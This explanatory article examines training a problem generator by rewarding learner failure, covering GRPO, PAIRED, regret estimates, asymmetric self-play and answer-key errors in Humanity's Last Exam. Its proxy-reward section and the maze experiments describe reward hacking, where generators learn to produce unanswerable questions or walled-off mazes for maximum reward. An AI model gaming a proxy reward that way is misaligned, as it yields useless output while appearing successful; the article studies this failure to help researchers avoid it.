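# Rewarding a generator for inputs that a learner finds hard

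## How a generator is trained against a learner, and why failure is a poor sign of difficulty

A machine learning model usually trains on problems that people have collected beforehand. In some schemes, a second model, the generator, instead writes new problems during training and earns a reward for good ones. The first model, the learner, attempts these problems and learns from the results. Such a scheme needs some measure of how good a problem is, and the easiest one to obtain is how often the learner gets it wrong. But the learner also gets a problem wrong when the problem has no answer.

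Papers variously call the generator a proposer, challenger, setter, conjecturer, questioner, teacher or adversary, and the learner a solver, student or protagonist. The generator may write a maths question, a Python program, a theorem or a maze, and in a few schemes it is a person working for pay. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the arrangement asymmetric self-play and traces it to work from 2017 and 2018 by Sukhbaatar, Florensa and their colleagues, in which one program set goals for another in navigation and control tasks. The arrangement developed from ordinary self-play, where an agent plays a zero-sum game against itself.

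### One round of training

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes the classic form of the loop. A round runs as follows.

1. The generator receives a prompt, perhaps with some past problems or a seed theorem in it, and writes an input.
2. The learner makes k separate attempts at that input. Eight is a common number.
3. A verifier, meaning a program or model that checks answers, gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. For a maths question it usually compares the attempt with a reference answer. For a formal proof, a proof checker needs no reference.
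4. The average of the k marks is the solve rate, s. Three correct attempts out of eight give s = 0.375.
5. One update makes the learner's correct attempts more probable, and another makes the generator's well-rewarded inputs more probable. The next round starts with both slightly changed.

The generator and the learner may be two separate models, or a single model working from two different prompts.

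The learner's half of this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. Earlier practice took the reward from a model of human preferences. *Tulu 3* put a checking function in its place, which returns a fixed positive amount for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. To turn such rewards into an update, the trainer also needs a standard of comparison, and a common one comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same prompt and scores each against the group:

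advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As *CoRPO* (2025) points out, the advantage compares an output with the others sampled in its group, not with an absolute standard of correctness. With marks of 1 and 0, the group mean is s, the fraction of attempts that succeed. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

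The generator is trained with the same calculation, applied to whole inputs instead of attempts. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the generator writes a group of candidate tasks from one prompt, and GRPO compares each task's reward with the rest of the group. An input therefore becomes more probable if it scores higher than the others in its group, even if it isn't a good input.

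### Why a fixed set of problems runs out

If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from that problem. In *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the number of problems with only correct attempts kept growing during training. *DAPO* therefore kept sampling until the batch contained only problems with both successes and failures. This was the last in a series of changes, and it raised the trained model's score from 42 to 50 per cent on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students.

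Solve rates just above zero are not much more useful for training than zero. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the update then depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed, which makes the signal sparse and noisy.

Problems in a fixed set therefore stop being useful as the learner improves, while the hardest ones never contribute, so someone has to supply new problems of intermediate difficulty. Doing this by hand is slow. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) attributes the effort to making tasks both achievable and challenging, with checks that resist cheating, and cites one team's report of five months of human effort on data generation. Asking an untrained model for problems is fast, but Wolf and colleagues observe that the results tend to be trivial, impossible or ill-posed.

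This is the reason for training the generator too. Bailey and colleagues write that learning in such a system is unbounded in principle, because the generator can keep posing new problems at the edge of what the learner can do. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these problems must be solvable, diverse, and calibrated to the learner's current ability. The solve rate directly measures only calibration.

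### Paying for failure

The plainest generator reward is

r = 1 − s

The generator earns 0 for an input that the learner always solves and 1 for an input that the learner never solves. We can call this, and any other reward that rises as the solve rate falls, a "stumping reward". *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a learner that maximises its expected reward on the generator's tasks and a generator that maximises the difficulty of those tasks for the current learner.

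People use this reward because it takes almost no extra compute and adjusts as the learner improves. The learner already has to attempt the problems for its own training, and the reward for a problem falls once the learner can solve it.

But a low solve rate is evidence of difficulty only so far as nothing else produces one, and several other things do. A verifier can mark an attempt wrong because:

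- the input is hard, and the attempt really is mistaken;
- the input has no solution, perhaps because its conditions conflict or a needed fact is missing;
- the input has several defensible answers, and the attempt gives one that the verifier does not accept;
- the reference answer is wrong, so that correct attempts fail to match it;
- the grader is at fault, for instance because it does not recognise an equivalent way of writing the answer.

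A learner may fail because an input is hard or because it is faulty, and only the hard inputs are useful. An input is well-posed if it has enough information to fix exactly one correct answer, or one set of equivalent answers. Missing facts and ambiguous wording make an input ill-posed. A wrong reference answer or a bad grader can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong even when the question is well worded, so reading the question alone will not always reveal the fault.

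All of these occur in practice, even in material where nobody was rewarding failure. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) collected 48 measurements on each problem in a set, then examined the problems with the fewest passes. Three were ambiguously worded. After these were repaired, in one case by accepting both defensible readings, the models passed them 39, 36 and 34 times out of 48. On another problem, with 5 passes, the decisive part of the answer differed from the reference by 6.5 per cent, while the grader allowed 5. The researchers excluded that problem because it was too close to the grading boundary to count as a clean failure.

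Because grading was a concern, *DAPO* rewrote its maths questions so that every answer was an integer, which a simple rule can parse.

When a language model writes the questions, the faults are mostly in the substance. *CoDiQ* (2026), a method for generating difficult questions, sorted its failures and found that most of the unsolvable questions lacked a definition or other information, or set contradictory conditions. Formatting errors were negligible. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a human audit of 150 synthetic programming tasks, in which 90.0 per cent were well-defined and 87.3 per cent had a correct reference solution. About one task in eight therefore had a wrong reference solution, even without any pressure on the generator to make a learner fail. The audit also found wrong expected outputs in the tests of 12.7 per cent of tasks, nearly all from a single mechanical error that the developers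 later filtered out. The sample is small and comes from one pipeline with unusually elaborate checking, so a less careful pipeline could easily do worse.

Faulty inputs are concentrated at low solve rates, so even a fault rate of one in ten can make the stumping reward unreliable. Suppose that 10 inputs in 100 are faulty and always have s = 0, and that the learner also fails every attempt on a fifth of the 90 valid ones. Then 10 of the 28 inputs with s = 0 are faulty, or 36 per cent. If the learner improves until it fails every attempt on only one valid input in fifty, an average of 1.8 valid inputs remain at s = 0 beside the same 10 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises to 85 per cent. Practice makes valid problems easier but doesn't help with a question that is missing a fact, so the stumping reward gets less reliable as the learner improves, even if the generator does not change.

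On 13.1 per cent of the tasks in *X-Coder*, a solution by DeepSeek's R1 model passed fewer than a fifth of the tests. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the figure was 3.1 per cent. *X-Coder* takes these remaining cases as a practical sign of flaws in the tasks, such as ambiguity, missing specifications, insolubility or wrong test labels. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), who build computer tasks in *CalibForge*, also allow that when every solver fails, the task may be too difficult, underspecified or broken. They keep a task only if at least one solver has succeeded at it. The stumping reward would instead give the generator full marks for a task that every solver fails.

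### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes a group of four inputs, and the learner attempts each one eight times. Two of the inputs are sound. The learner solves the first, a moderate problem, four times and the second, a hard one, once. The third input gives a train's speed and departure time and asks when the train arrives, but omits the distance. The reference answer is 3 pm, and no attempt produces it. The fourth asks how many primes there are below 30. The learner correctly answers 10 every time, but the reference answer is 9.

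| Input | Correct attempts | s | Reward, 1 − s | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate problem | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.344 |
| Hard, valid problem | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | +0.031 |
| Needed fact missing | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | +0.156 |
| Wrong reference answer | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | +0.156 |

The mean reward is 0.844. Each faulty input's reward is five times as far above the mean as the hard valid problem's. GRPO then divides all four differences by the same standard deviation, which leaves that ratio unchanged. The generator's next update therefore reinforces each faulty input about five times as strongly as the hard valid problem, the only input it was meant to produce more often. The moderate problem loses probability, although it gives the learner an even mix of successes and failures to learn from. The question about primes is easy, but it earns the top reward because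 the answer key has one wrong digit.

The faulty inputs also shrink the hard problem's margin over the group mean, although its own reward stays at 0.875. If the group held only the two valid problems, the mean would be 0.688 and the hard problem's margin would be 0.188, six times its margin in the table. With a third faulty input in the group, the margin is exactly zero. With a fourth, it is negative, and the update makes the generator less likely to write hard valid problems.

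The two faulty inputs only waste the learner's effort, because all eight rewards are equal and the advantages are therefore zero. A filter like *DAPO*'s would remove them from the learner's batch, but if the generator's reward remains 1 − s, the generator still gets a reward of 1 for writing them.

Intermediate-difficulty rewards are low or zero when the learner always or never succeeds, so the generator would gain little or nothing from either input. But they could still reward a question with a wrong answer key. Suppose that one attempt in eight had miscounted the primes and answered 9, matching the key. The solve rate would be 0.125, the same as for the hard valid problem. Training would also reinforce the error, since the miscount would get an advantage of +2.65 and the seven correct answers −0.38 each. A validity gate addresses this more directly by keeping inputs that fail some check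 out of the training data or the generator's reward, provided that the check can detect a wrong answer key.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The stumping reward is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what is actually wanted, which here is an input's value for teaching or testing the learner. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a threshold, which is the true reward achieved by some base policy, such as the model before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy brings the true reward below the threshold.

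A second calculation shows how a proxy can satisfy the first condition and still fail. Suppose an untrained generator writes ten inputs: nine valid ones, with solve rates s of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and one that nobody could answer. Let the true reward be 1 − s for a valid input and 0 for a faulty one. (This is a simplification, since harder inputs are not always more useful.) Across the ten inputs, the stumping reward and the true reward have a correlation of about 0.45, which looks reasonable for a measure that is easy to compute. But the unanswerable input earns the highest stumping reward. A generator that learns to write only unanswerable inputs raises its average stumping reward from 0.55 to 1, while the average true reward drops from 0.45 to 0.

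The correlation held for the inputs the generator wrote at the start, but optimisation then changed what it wrote. Skalse and colleagues show that there is little room to avoid this by choosing a better proxy. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. Non-trivial exceptions exist for restricted sets of policies, so limiting what the generator can produce may help where changing the proxy does not.

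Degenerate inputs are inputs that earn the generator's reward but are useless to the learner. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls the ease of producing them a critical flaw of the basic two-model scheme, because an invalid problem reduces the learner's accuracy to zero, which gives the generator a high reward. This can happen even if the generator can't tell a hard question from a broken one. Its update raises the probability of whatever text came before a high reward, and leaving a fact out of a question is much easier than devising a hard one.

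## An adversary that builds mazes: minimax training and the PAIRED method

Researchers in reinforcement learning encountered impossible inputs while training agents to navigate mazes. An agent that has learned to cross one maze often fails in a slightly different one, so developers train it on many. The simplest method, domain randomisation, places the walls, the start and the goal at random, but random walls rarely form anything like a maze. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing layouts to suit the current learner. They called this approach unsupervised environment design. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, and a generator fills them in. Researchers call each finished layout a level.

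### Minimax training

An older approach hands the open features to an adversary and rewards it with the negative of the learner's return:

r = −U(learner)

The return U is the total reward that an agent collects in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The learner is trained to maximise U and the adversary to minimise it, hence the name minimax. This training is meant to produce an agent that copes with the worst conditions and therefore with all the others.

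If the learner's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, its average return is the solve rate s, so the minimax reward −s ranks mazes exactly as the stumping reward 1 − s does. The return cannot fall below 0, and a goal with walls on every side keeps it at 0 for every possible learner, whereas a difficult maze keeps it there only until the learner finds the route. A maze with a walled-off goal therefore gives the generator the highest possible reward however much the learner trains, but the learner gains nothing from it. The minimax generators that Dennis and colleagues trained did build mazes with unreachable goals.

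Dennis and colleagues also tested the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an adversary that applied extra torque to its joints. They capped the adversary's strength at a tenth of the robot's own and raised the cap to full strength over 300 iterations. After that point the minimax adversary could make the task unsolvable, and the learner's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. A cap can evidently keep minimax training useful for a while, but someone has to know where to set it.

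### Paying the generator for regret

The remedy that Dennis and colleagues proposed is PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the learner. A second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same mazes, and the generator earns the difference:

r = U(antagonist) − U(learner)

Regret is the gap between the best return any agent could achieve and the learner's return. PAIRED estimates it by using the antagonist in place of the best possible agent. The antagonist and the generator train to widen the estimated gap, while the learner trains to narrow it. To reduce noise, both agents attempt each maze several times, and the estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average.

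The maze environment gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. Suppose it allows 250 steps and each agent performs the same way on every attempt.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Learner's return | Minimax reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, which both cross in 10 steps | 0.964 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0 |
| Short maze, which only the antagonist solves, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
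| Long maze, which only the antagonist solves, in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Solvable maze that defeats both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax reward is the same for a maze with a walled-off goal as for any other maze that the learner fails. Under regret, the walled-off maze earns no more than an empty room. The short maze also earns more than the long one, because the antagonist gets more reward for solving a maze quickly. The generator therefore earns the most from the easiest maze that the learner still fails, and once the learner can solve short mazes, only longer ones earn a reward. The drawback, shown in the fourth row, is that a valid but very hard maze earns nothing until the antagonist can solve it.

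Dennis and colleagues connect the two objectives to an older debate about decisions under ignorance, in which Wald judged an option by its worst outcome and Savage by its worst regret. Suppose one policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, scores 0 in each of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Wald would choose the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. Savage would choose the second because its worst regret is 1, while the first policy's is 100.

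They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, with the generator and antagonist jointly making their best response to the learner, the learner's policy minimises its worst-case regret. If the rewards for success and failure are also far enough apart, and some policy solves every solvable maze, the learner's policy must solve them all too. However, training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. As *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains, the curriculum determines what the learner experiences and the learner's behaviour determines the next curriculum, so the training distribution keeps shifting. This adds to the instability that ordinary deep reinforcement learning already has.

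### The maze experiments

The mazes were grids of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, leaving 169 tiles free. The generator placed the learner, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time. The learner saw only a window of 5 by 5 tiles. For the minimax comparison, Dennis and colleagues kept the generator's design and removed the antagonist. For the random comparison, they drew every position uniformly. They tested the trained learners on six unfamiliar kinds of layout without further training. The learner from each of five training runs had ten attempts per layout.

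All three methods transferred well to the two tests that changed only the number of blocks, although minimax was significantly worse on one of them. The differences were largest on the mazes that a person had designed to be hard, where PAIRED did best but still failed in most trials. In Labyrinth, the PAIRED learners succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, the minimax learners in 10 per cent and the randomly trained learners in none. In Maze, with 50 trials per method, the PAIRED learners succeeded in nine (18 per cent) and the others in none.

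The generated mazes help explain the result. As PAIRED training went on, the shortest route from start to goal grew longer, and the learner completed longer routes. Minimax learners completed routes about as long as those completed by learners trained on random mazes, even when Dennis and colleagues used populations of adversaries and learners.

PAIRED itself failed with a different generator design, which went through all 169 tiles in order and placed the learner, the goal, a block or nothing on each. Solved paths averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the usual design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the new generator, when untrained, produced mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score 0 on an impossible maze, so its regret is also 0, and a generator that produces little else gets almost no signal about how to improve.

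### Goals that the generator has already reached

Three years before PAIRED, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had dealt with solvability in a different way. Their generator, Alice, sets a task by doing it. Alice acts in the environment for a while and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and the learner, Bob, must reach the state in which Alice stopped. In the "reverse" version, Bob takes over from there and must restore the starting state. The rewards depend on the time that each takes:

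Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Here t_A and t_B are Alice's and Bob's times and γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the time Alice left unused. Suppose an episode has 80 steps and Bob fails. If the task took Alice 10 steps, t_B is 70 and her reward is 60γ. Her reward falls to 20γ for a 30-step task and to zero for a 40-step task. As with regret in PAIRED, the reward is highest for the simplest task that the learner cannot yet do.

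OpenAI's robotics team used a reward much closer to simply rewarding the generator when the learner fails. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), Alice moved objects on a table with a simulated robot arm, and the final arrangement became Bob's goal. Alice earned 5 if Bob failed and 0 if Bob succeeded. In tests not used for training, Bob could push, flip, lift and stack blocks, while a baseline that combined several hand-designed curricula could not learn to lift or stack. Rewarding failure worked here, with hardly any change to the reward, because Alice could only set goals that it had just reached with the same arm from the same starting position.

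Alice could still demonstrate a poor goal, such as knocking an object off the table. Plappert and colleagues therefore ended the episode if an object fell or nothing had moved, gave Alice a reward of 1 for a valid goal, and deducted 3 if an object ended up outside a set area. Bob also might not be able to learn to reach a demonstrated goal by trial and error, so when it failed, they normally also trained it to imitate Alice's movements. Without this imitation, Bob failed all the block tests.

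The guarantee of solvability depends on the environment. The repeat version needs an environment that can be reset to the same starting state, which is why Plappert and colleagues trained in a simulator. The same actions must also lead to the same result, or Alice may succeed through luck that Bob cannot repeat. The reverse version needs actions that can be undone, at least nearly, because Alice's route from A to B does not show that anyone can get from B to A. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, because coasting down is far easier than climbing up. They also warn that if the environment is not fully reversible, Alice could maximise its reward by concentrating on a task that is much harder to undo than to do.

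Even if every goal is reachable, the goals may cover very little. In a swimming task, Alice came to favour one direction and mostly taught Bob to move that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that the objective rewards Alice for finding the single hardest thing for Bob and gives her no extra reward for variety. Alice can also set tasks only by acting within an existing environment, whereas PAIRED's generator builds the environment.

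### Estimating regret without an optimal agent

PAIRED's solvability check depends on its antagonist's skill. If the antagonist cannot solve a valid maze, the generator gets the same reward as for a maze whose goal is walled off. A weak antagonist therefore makes the generator neglect hard mazes but never rewards it for impossible ones. This is the safer error, though it limits how difficult the curriculum can become. Dennis and colleagues worried that this would happen if the antagonist stopped improving, so they tried using whichever agent in a population performed best on each maze. The resulting learners still beat those trained with the minimax and random methods on the hard layouts, but did worse than those trained with the original fixed antagonist.

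Later researchers mostly dropped the trained generator. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, observe that it is hard to keep such generators' levels diverse, and that methods which replay random levels tend to do better. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports making PAIRED perform comparably, partly by adding a bonus for less predictable behaviour. The best-known replay method, Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), draws levels at random, scores them, and trains the learner repeatedly on the levels that score highly. Its successor, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels.

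These methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the learner's own attempts and from its value function, a learned prediction of the return still to come. Two estimates are common:

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return that the learner has ever achieved on the level, subtracts the predicted return at each step, and averages the differences.
- Positive value loss (PVL) averages the amounts by which results exceeded the prediction, counting any shortfall as zero.

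Both should give low scores to a maze whose goal is walled off, because the learner's best return there is poor and nothing goes better than expected. But if the value function underestimates the learner's chances in a maze the learner always solves, MaxMC gives that maze a positive score even though no regret remains.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested what the two scores track. They used JaxNav, a simulated robot navigation task, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across the range of solve rates. They measured how much the robot could still learn from a level as s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate. MaxMC did not correlate with this measure and correlated slightly with s. PVL correlated weakly with s(1 − s), but was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside useful ones. The researchers suspect the value function is the cause, because returns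 are hard to predict when the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

The levels that the methods had stored for training show the same pattern. With either score, the learner's average solve rate on the levels stored by PLR and ACCEL was between 84 and 97 per cent. The methods were designed to find the learner's weaknesses, but they spent most of their training on levels it had already mastered.

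Rutherford and colleagues don't blame regret itself. Their comparison method, Perfect Regret, drew only solvable levels, scored them by 1 − s, and matched the best method in their JaxNav tests. The same score performed poorly when the method could also draw unsolvable levels, because it favoured those. This is probably the most direct evidence in the maze literature on the stumping reward, since only the supply of unsolvable levels differed between the two cases. Perfect Regret was an oracle, however, because it required advance knowledge of which levels were solvable.

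### Selecting by s(1 − s)

The practical alternative in *No Regrets* is Sampling For Learnability (SFL). It draws a large batch of random levels, 5,000 in the JaxNav runs, and lets the current learner attempt them. It ranks the levels by

learnability = s(1 − s)

and keeps the top of the list for the next stretch of training, after which it draws a new batch. The score is 0 at s = 0 and s = 1, about 0.11 at s = 0.125, and at its maximum of 0.25 when s = 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues take the formula from earlier work by Tzannetos and others. They read s as the chance that an attempt provides a success to learn from and 1 − s as the room left for improvement.

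A single success shows that a maze is solvable, provided the simulator correctly detects arrival at the goal. The learner's own attempts therefore serve the same purpose as PAIRED's antagonist. The average solve rate on the levels SFL selected was 59 per cent, and their average learnability was 0.22, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the levels PLR and ACCEL stored.

To compare the learners, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and measured each learner on the small percentage it handled worst. SFL did better than the replay methods on this measure in JaxNav, Minigrid mazes and a third environment, XLand-Minigrid. On the hand-designed Minigrid mazes, most methods performed about the same. SFL's extra attempts added little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel. A JaxNav run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR.

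Excluding levels that the learner always or never solves accounts for only part of the benefit. When Rutherford and colleagues gave the same score to every level with a solve rate s strictly between 0 and 1, this score still beat the replay methods but did worse than s(1 − s). A score that resembled true regret but gave 0 to levels the learner never solved did as well as s(1 − s) in JaxNav but struggled in XLand-Minigrid.

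SFL cannot distinguish valid levels that the learner has not yet solved from impossible ones, so it rejects both. When several robots share a level, SFL adds up their learnability scores, and it occasionally selected levels on which some robots could not reach their goals. Rutherford and colleagues consider these levels useful because the other robots can still learn from them. They restrict SFL to tasks with deterministic dynamics and a plain success or failure, because a level decided by a coin toss would always have s = 0.5 and receive the maximum score, even though it offers nothing to learn. SFL also does not train a generator, so it depends on random sampling to produce levels worth selecting.

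### Larger environments and newer estimates

Papers published since 2024 use different scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts s(1 − s), citing Rutherford's results as the reason. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) keeps regret as the objective in a system that chooses both the environment and the other players in it. The paper's reason is that regret is low both for levels that are too easy and for levels that nobody can solve.

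Mead and colleagues challenge the reliance on random levels, using mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. The door rarely blocks the only route, but the maze is much harder when it does. Useful layouts are even rarer on larger grids, where they find that replay methods fail. They return to a trained generator, but have it build only the part of the maze that the learner is about to see. The generator then receives rewards throughout the episode instead of one reward for a finished maze.

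Mead and colleagues also replace the estimate of regret. MaxMC needs at least one good attempt, which learners seldom make on the hardest levels. Their measure, maximised negative advantage, instead compares the best outcome the value function predicted along the way with what followed. If the learner comes within sight of the goal, at a predicted return of 0.8, but then wanders off and gets nothing, the score at that point is close to 0.8. They report that the measure improves on earlier regret estimates, and that combining it with the new generator consistently beats existing methods, by a margin that widens as the environment grows.

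These results weaken the case for s(1 − s) as the standard choice, at least in large environments, where measuring s for enough levels takes a lot of computation and random sampling finds few good ones. But the new measure can also give high scores to impossible levels. If a learner is standing next to a goal sealed behind a wall, the value function can predict success, so the learner appears to have missed a chance to succeed. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved. They call these levels "approximately unsolvable", a category that includes every solvable maze that is still too hard for the learner.

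## People paid to write questions that models fail: Humanity's Last Exam and earlier datasets

A simulator can show whether a robot or a maze-runner reached its goal, but an exam question usually comes with only its writer's answer. A model can therefore fail a question because that answer is wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 public test questions for language models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised it because leading models were scoring above 90 per cent on older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how they gathered the questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The contributors acted as the generator and existing models as the learner, although the organisers only tested the models and did not train them.

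Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool, which paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. But reviewers only looked at questions that the models had failed, so a good question that the models could answer earned nothing.

Each contributor supplied a question, a short answer and a written solution. The submission system put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also to two more OpenAI models if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that might be a lucky guess. GPT-4o graded each response by comparing it with the contributor's answer. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

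Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions in their fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. In the second, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers can seldom find a mistake in a specialised derivation that quickly, though they may have time to notice that a question is vague.

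After publication, the organisers ran a bug bounty, recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search. The search step was unlikely to catch wrong answers because it covered only questions on which a model with a search tool had matched the official answer.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published a check of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports a sample of 321 text-only questions. FutureHouse used its own literature agent, Crow, and independent experts. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about 50 per cent. The verdict on the other 20 per cent or so depended on how one read the question.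 The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 per cent were faulty and that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set.

An answer that contradicts published research is not always wrong, because the research may be mistaken or out of date. In the current version of their paper, Phan and colleagues write that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which an outsider cannot easily check in the literature. Others ask for the most plausible of several options, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will object to a question that works as intended. Phan and colleagues also argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases a reviewer knew of a decisive source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed.

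Their own estimate comes from two audits of 200 questions each, in which the original writers could answer objections. After the first audit, the organisers removed or revised the kinds of question that had caused trouble, such as those with open-ended formats or rounded numbers. The second audit found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 per cent for the public set. If that rate is based on all 200 questions, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement on about 18 per cent. This rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule that Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's.

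Much of the gap between 18 and 29 per cent therefore seems to come from the rule for counting a question as faulty. Under the organisers' rule, the writer can explain an obscure but correct answer, but the writer also has a prize or an authorship at stake. Neither rule measures error exactly, since experts can wrongly reject a sound answer or share the writer's mistake. But even the lowest estimate, 15.4 per cent, would be about 385 of the 2,500 questions, in a set that had already been through two rounds of review and some repair.

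The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version that they would update in response to feedback.

### The 2026 revision

A larger re-audit followed in February 2026 from Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, while several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two expert teams independently drafted corrections that preserved what the question was meant to test, and internal experts settled the final wording. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" group because the reviewers could not establish whether they were valid.

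These counts do not mean that three-quarters of HLE was wrong, because some revisions changed only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score, and an uncertain question may be sound. Test results allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues ran several models on the text-only questions before and after correction, and separately on those whose wording or answer had changed. Four of the models scored as follows.

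| Model | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected | All questions, original | All questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |

GPT-5.2 gained about 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about 26 per cent of the set. The same calculation gives 24 to 29 per cent across the seven models in the results. So the correction seems to have altered the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only benchmark, although some changes may have been small.

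All seven models also did somewhat better on the corrected versions of these questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. If the questions had passed the original filter because they were unusually hard, they should have stayed hard after correction. The higher scores suggest that the earlier models had failed many of them because the questions were faulty.

One reason to discount this a little is that Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and let models suggest repairs. Human experts made the decisions, but the process may still have favoured corrections that matched the models' usual answers. A wrong answer key would also have attracted less suspicion if the models made the same mistake.

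In the revised questions, Zhai and colleagues found that incorrect answers were the most common answer fault in every subject, making up about 70 per cent of these faults in chemistry and 97 per cent in biology and medicine. Unclear or incomplete answers were much rarer. Among the questions that failed the first stage, more than 92 per cent of those in mathematics and in biology and medicine had a valid question statement, so a check only of whether the question made sense would have passed nearly all of them.

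One example concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model both drafts and checks the text. In theory the rate is exactly 1, because both copies assign every word the same probability. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different hardware routines can produce slightly different numbers, so a model that answered 1 was marked wrong.

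A chemistry question had no correct answer because no lipid fit the inconsistent molecular masses it gave for a protein complex and its attached lipids. With the masses corrected, the missing lipid has a mass of 1,501 daltons, which matches that of cardiolipin.

### How honest submissions become a faulty test

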